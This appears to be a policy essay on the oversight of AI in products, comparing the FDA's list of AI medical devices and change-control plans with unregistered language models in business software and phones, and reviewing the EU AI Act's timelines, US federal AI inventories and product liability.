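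The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show that AI made the system more dangerous. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons were also using the system nine times as often, the risk per operation would be the same. The reports don't include the number of operations, so nobody can calculate the risk from them.

Some faults cannot show up in any single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. Each of the 70 wrong predictions is defensible, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. The fault is obvious only to someone who can compare all 100 predictions with the outcomes.

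### Changing a model after clearance

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA authorisation before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. They can document smaller changes in their own records instead. These rules could slow improvements to an AI model, because each retraining might require another application.

A law passed in 2022 lets device manufacturers ask for approval of changes in advance. They do this by submitting an optional *predetermined change control plan*, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides into three parts. The first lists the intended changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. If a change follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another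 FDA review.

For example, the maker of stroke-detection software might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes. To use the software for a different disease, the maker would probably need a new application because the plan didn't include that change.

The choice of test affects which failures are caught. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test images come from a common scanner and 100 from a rare one. If a new version detects 95% of strokes on the common scanner but only 60% on the rare one, it detects 91.5% overall and passes. A separate minimum for each type of scanner would catch the problem, but someone has to think of it when writing the plan.

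These updates also make the public list less informative. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. Two hospitals may therefore run different versions of the same listed product. According to Alshahrani, only two device names on the list mention a change plan, and finding the other devices that have one would require reading the decision summaries.

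The FDA's guidance on how manufacturers should monitor a model after sale is less settled. In a January 2025 draft, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the agency wrote that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year. In August 2026, the agency also asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

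### A language model with no register

No comparable list covers language models in phones or business software. Software that checks expense claims, for instance, might use several hundred written rules to flag suspicious receipts. The company that sells it could replace those rules with a language model that reads each receipt and decides whether to reject it. Employees would still upload receipts to the same page and get the same kind of answer.

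If the language model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the text of each request and knows which company's account sent it, but may not know what the product does with the answer. Anthropic's usage studies had a similar limit.

The software company knows the most about how the product uses the model. It chose the model, wrote its instructions and can record its inputs and outputs. It can also test a new version before switching to it. But it usually cannot examine the training data, and it may have to switch when the developer retires an old version.

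The buyer sees which claims the product rejects, but the contract or the sales material may be the only evidence that it contains AI. An accountant could have read the old rules and found the one that rejected a receipt. The accountant can ask a language model why it rejected a receipt, but its answer may not reflect how it reached the decision.

No American regulator routinely examines software of this kind before sale. An agency could investigate after a complaint and demand the company's records, but the company may not have kept any.

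A fault can be too small for any one customer to notice. Suppose an update raises the share of valid claims that the software wrongly rejects from 2% to 4%. An office that submits 50 valid claims a month would see two wrong rejections instead of one, and would probably put the difference down to chance. If 10,000 such offices use the product, the software would wrongly reject another 10,000 valid employee claims a month. The software company could detect the increase by tracking how often customers overturn a rejection.

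When the model runs on a phone, there may be no central record. Since 2025 Apple has let app makers use the language model built into recent iPhones, which works without an internet connection. The user's text can stay on the phone, which is good for privacy but also means that neither Apple nor the app maker automatically learns what the model wrote. They can test the model and ask users to send feedback, but they may never find out about an error that only one user saw.

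Without a register, an organization harmed by a product's AI errors may be the one to notice them, as happened with Apple's summaries of phone notifications. In December 2024 one summary falsely told users that the BBC had reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained publicly, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. The BBC had a reputation to protect and enough influence to get a response, unlike most people a bad summary would affect.

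### Four questions about oversight

Any product containing AI raises four questions about oversight: who knows the AI is there, who records what it does, who can inspect it, and who finds out when it fails. An *oversight gap* exists when nobody responsible for the product's safety can do these things. The table gives typical answers.

| Question | Medical device on the FDA list | Language model in business software | Language model on a phone |
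|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows AI is present? | The manufacturer, the FDA and anyone who checks the list; patients and staff may not | The software company; the buyer, if the company says so | The phone maker and app maker; the user, if the app says so |
| Who records what it does? | The manufacturer or hospital, depending on the device; nobody keeps a national record of use | The software company, if it chooses to, and often the model's developer | Often nobody |
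| Who can inspect it? | The manufacturer, and the FDA through applications and inspections; outsiders have mainly the public summaries | The developer can examine the model; the software company can test it in the product | The developer can examine the model; app makers and researchers can test it on a phone |
| Who finds out when it fails? | The manufacturer and the FDA, if someone recognises the failure and reports it | The software company, if a customer complains or it tracks errors | The phone maker or app maker, if a user complains |

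The FDA list is mainly useful for answering the first question. The other three also have better answers for medical devices, but those come from the FDA's powers over manufacturers and its reporting rules. A similar public list of business software would not by itself show how often the software made mistakes.

Many of these gaps hardly matter. If a phone suggests a reply to a message, the user can read it before sending it. A gap is more serious when nobody checks the output and a mistake is harmful or hard to reverse. A register of every product containing AI would mostly list trivial uses, and officials might struggle to find the serious ones.

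### What the EU requires of AI in products

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" AI. One kind of high-risk AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under a safety law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. As adopted, Annex I included the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts.

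The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, prepare technical documentation and explain how to use the system safely. The system has to record events automatically and allow people to oversee it. After sale, the provider has to monitor how well the system performs. For AI in regulated products, these requirements would improve the answers to all four questions, except that an outsider would still have no list to check.

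But they don't apply yet. The original deadline for AI in products was August 2027. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed it by a year. Disagreements over Annex I had held up the negotiations, according to Mondaq. The table gives the main dates, with the two high-risk deadlines taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the dates for the transparency rules from the law firm Freshfields.

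| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for tools that had a grace period |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education |
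| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, a company selling an AI medical device in Europe has to follow EU medical device law, but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Developers of general-purpose models already have to give technical information to companies that build products with them, with some exceptions for open-source models. That should help the maker of the expense software understand the model it uses.

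The transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A customer service chatbot would normally have to identify itself as AI. A model that sorts receipts in the background does not deal directly with anyone, so the rule might not apply to it, even though its decisions affect employees.

The AI Act also creates a public database. Negotiators restored mandatory registration of high-risk systems in the 2026 agreement, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. But the 2024 Act requires registration for stand-alone systems, not for AI in Annex I products. Unless that changes, the database will not give Europe an equivalent of the FDA list, even after August 2028.

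### What US federal inventories cover

The US government publishes lists of its own uses of AI. A 2020 executive order required civilian agencies to prepare an inventory every year, and Congress made this law in 2022. The inventories describe what each agency uses AI for, such as sorting applications or examining medical images. They do not cover private companies' use of the same products.

The 2020 order also excluded AI research, defence and national security systems, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors and map software. The last exclusion was sensible when a word processor's AI mostly corrected spelling, because the public would have learned little from a list of every copy. A word processor can now draft the letter that refuses someone a benefit. An agency that applied the exclusion literally could leave that use out of its inventory, even though it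 would list a less important system it had built itself.

A better test would be what the agency uses the AI for, however common the software is. An official would then have to report using a word processor's AI to draft benefit decisions, but not to correct spelling. This test would depend on the agency knowing that its staff were using the feature, and business surveys have the same weakness.

### Are product liability and existing regulators enough?

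There is a good case that AI in products needs few new rules. Product law usually covers the whole product, so a patient can sue the manufacturer whether a gear or a neural network caused the injury. In 1996 the US Supreme Court allowed such lawsuits over devices cleared through 510(k), the route nearly all AI devices use. A manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its model, even if no official examines it.

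Existing regulators also understand the products. The FDA knows more about sinus surgery than a general AI regulator would. And if a regulator can measure the result that matters, it may not need to know whether AI produced it. Environmental regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust, without reading the engine's code.

European liability law will also soon be more favourable to people harmed by software. A new directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove.

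But liability depends on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to the product and thinking it worth a lawsuit. The TruDi patients knew they had suffered strokes and knew which system the surgeon had used. Their cases are still difficult, because the company they are suing says it only distributed the system, and a court order keeps some of the medical records and other evidence confidential. An employee who loses a $40 expense claim is unlikely to sue, even if the same fault cost thousands of other people money.

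Existing regulators also need staff who understand the technology. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and that another unit of around 30 people lost about a third of its staff. The health department says it is still recruiting. Many business products have no safety regulator, so there is no existing expertise to rely on.

Liability and existing regulators are most likely to be enough when a failure causes obvious harm that people can trace to a product. They work less well for small errors spread across many users, which only the company with the combined records can detect.

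Better records could help without a new regulator. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers of AI medical devices tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. Alshahrani suggests that public registers list what the AI does and whether the device has a change plan, and that incident reports let investigators link a failure to a particular AI function. For TruDi, investigators could have compared injury rates before and after the company added AI if they had known which software version was used in each operation and the total number of operations with each version.
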